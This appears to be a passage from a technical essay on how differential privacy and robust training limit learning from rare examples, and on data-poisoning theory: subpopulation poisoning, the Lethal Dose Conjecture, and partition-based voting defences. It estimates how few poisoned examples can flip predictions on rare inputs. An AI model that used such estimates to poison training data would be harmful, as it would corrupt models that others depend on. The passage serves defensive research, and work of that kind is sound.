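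The loss of accuracy from robust losses is easier to avoid than the loss from differentially private training. On clean CIFAR-10, the best robust losses in Hu and Ma's comparison did at least as well as cross-entropy. But average accuracy can hide poor performance on rare cases. While a network learns the common classes quickly, the probability it assigns to a rare case's label may stay near its starting value, where robust losses do least to raise it.

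### Why a model needs to learn from single examples

Vitaly Feldman argued in 2020 that ignoring a training example unlike any other is often a mistake. Natural data tend to have a long tail, meaning many groups that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of cases. When the training set contains only one member of a group, a model can't distinguish a fluke from a group that will appear again. If enough of these examples come from groups that will appear again, the model does better by memorizing their labels.

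Suppose that 10% of all photographs belong to 5,000 rare species, each with a frequency of 1 in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000 photographs, about 1,840 of these species appear exactly once, and together they account for 3.7% of future photographs. A model that ignores anything it has seen only once misclassifies most of that 3.7%, however well it handles the rest. Feldman proved more generally that a model's error exceeds the best achievable by the number of such single examples it gets wrong, multiplied by the average frequency of their groups.

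Differential privacy limits this kind of learning directly. Suppose there are 100 possible labels and nothing else in the data hints at which one a rare species has. Without any photograph of the species, the model is right 1% of the time. With j photographs, and ignoring δ, it can be right at most e^(jε) times as often. To reach 90%, it needs at least

j = ln(90)/ε

photographs, which is 5 at ε = 1 and 45 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.009, the level that gives a useful bound against 250 poisoned documents, it needs 500.

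The privacy formula limits the influence of the honest photographs and the attacker's examples in the same way. If 250 poisoned examples can't raise the probability of an answer from 1% to more than 10%, then neither can 250 correct ones. This limit conflicts with learning from a few examples, which is possible only if those few can change the model's answers. Pretraining on public data can reduce the conflict, because the model may already have learned what distinguishes the species.

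### Who loses accuracy

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov reported in 2019 that DP-SGD reduces accuracy much more for underrepresented groups than for common ones. For example, a model that classified faces by gender was less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and private training widened the gap. They found similar effects in other image tasks and in sentiment analysis.

They attribute the effect to clipping and noise together. A small group often has larger gradients because the model fits it badly, so clipping removes more of its contribution. The noise is equally strong whether the group has ten examples or 10,000. In the earlier linear calculation for DP-SGD, four honest examples of a rare case shift the trained model by only one standard deviation of the noise, which is barely distinguishable from chance. Oprea and Jagielski's experiments also suggest that private training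 fails most often on the inputs that are easiest to poison.

Private training doesn't always widen the gap between demographic groups. Berrada and colleagues reported that their private medical classifiers, which started from strong pretrained networks, showed no larger differences between groups than ordinary classifiers did. This fits Feldman's argument, since a group that is rare in the private data may be well represented in the public pretraining data.

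Ramesh and colleagues tested how often a new fact has to appear in the training data for a model to learn it. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes on invented statements, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated each statement between 1 and 60 times per pass. Without noise, the pretrained model learned statements that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the statements, even those that appeared 900 times in total.

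The test had only five statements at each frequency, and with a much larger dataset the same ε would need less noise in each average, so the thresholds shouldn't be applied to a model like VaultGemma. The noise prevented the learning, not the guarantee itself, which at ε = 13 allows even one example to change a probability by a factor of more than 400,000. This happened while ε was still far too large to give a useful bound against poisoning.

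### Poisoning a small group

An attacker can also exploit the long tail. In 2021, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues introduced subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker aims to make a model fail on one group of similar inputs. The attack needs no trigger, because the model fails on the group's ordinary members, and overall accuracy hardly changes if the group is small. The researchers proved that under some assumptions no defence can prevent such an attack, because a cluster of wrong labels can look just like a small group for which those labels are correct.

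*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that an attacker who knows the clean distribution can reduce any learner's prediction on a given test input to no better than a guess by adding or removing on the order of n/m training examples. Here n is the size of the training set, and m is the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict the input's most likely label with a fixed reliability. With n = 50,000, the attack needs about 100 examples when m is 500 and about 2 when m is 25,000, up to a constant factor.

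If a learner needs m examples to learn a case, and one training example in m is poisoned, a random sample of m examples contains one poisoned example on average. Each test input has its own m, so an attack far too small to affect a common case may be enough to affect a rare one.

The paper proves the rule for two simple tasks. In the first, every input has its own unrelated label, so the model can only memorise. If there are 25,000 such inputs, a training set of 50,000 contains each about twice, and the attacker needs to change only those two examples. In the second, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and needs to learn only each group's label. The number of clean examples it needs grows with the number of groups, and the number of poisoned examples it can tolerate shrinks at the same rate.

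A more general argument compares two possible worlds in which the same input has different correct labels. Let Δ be the total variation distance between their data distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two distributions. Telling the worlds apart requires at least on the order of 1/Δ clean examples, and an attacker can make data from one look exactly like data from the other by changing an average of Δn of the n training examples. The paper applies this argument to classes that follow overlapping normal distributions and treats the result as a proof of the rule in that case.

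The first part of the argument gives only a minimum for m, and the true number can be much larger when labels are noisy. Suppose 10,000 training examples all show the same input, and 55% of them have the correct label. A majority vote among about 160 of them is right 90% of the time, so n/m is about 60. An attacker would have to add about 1,000 wrong labels to overturn the majority among all 10,000. If only 51% are correct, m rises to about 4,100 and n/m falls to about 2, but the attacker still needs about 200 wrong labels. The ratio between the number of wrong labels needed and n/m keeps growing as the labels get noisier, so the rule can't hold with one constant for every task. The rule is more convincing where labels are nearly always right and the difficulty is having seen too few examples.

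In such cases a defender can gain robustness by reducing m. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* tested this with Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Better data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image) let each model reach the same accuracy with less data, so the data could be split into more parts. The vote could then withstand roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on a set of traffic signs, at similar accuracy. Public pretraining should help for the same reason, if the public data is not poisoned.
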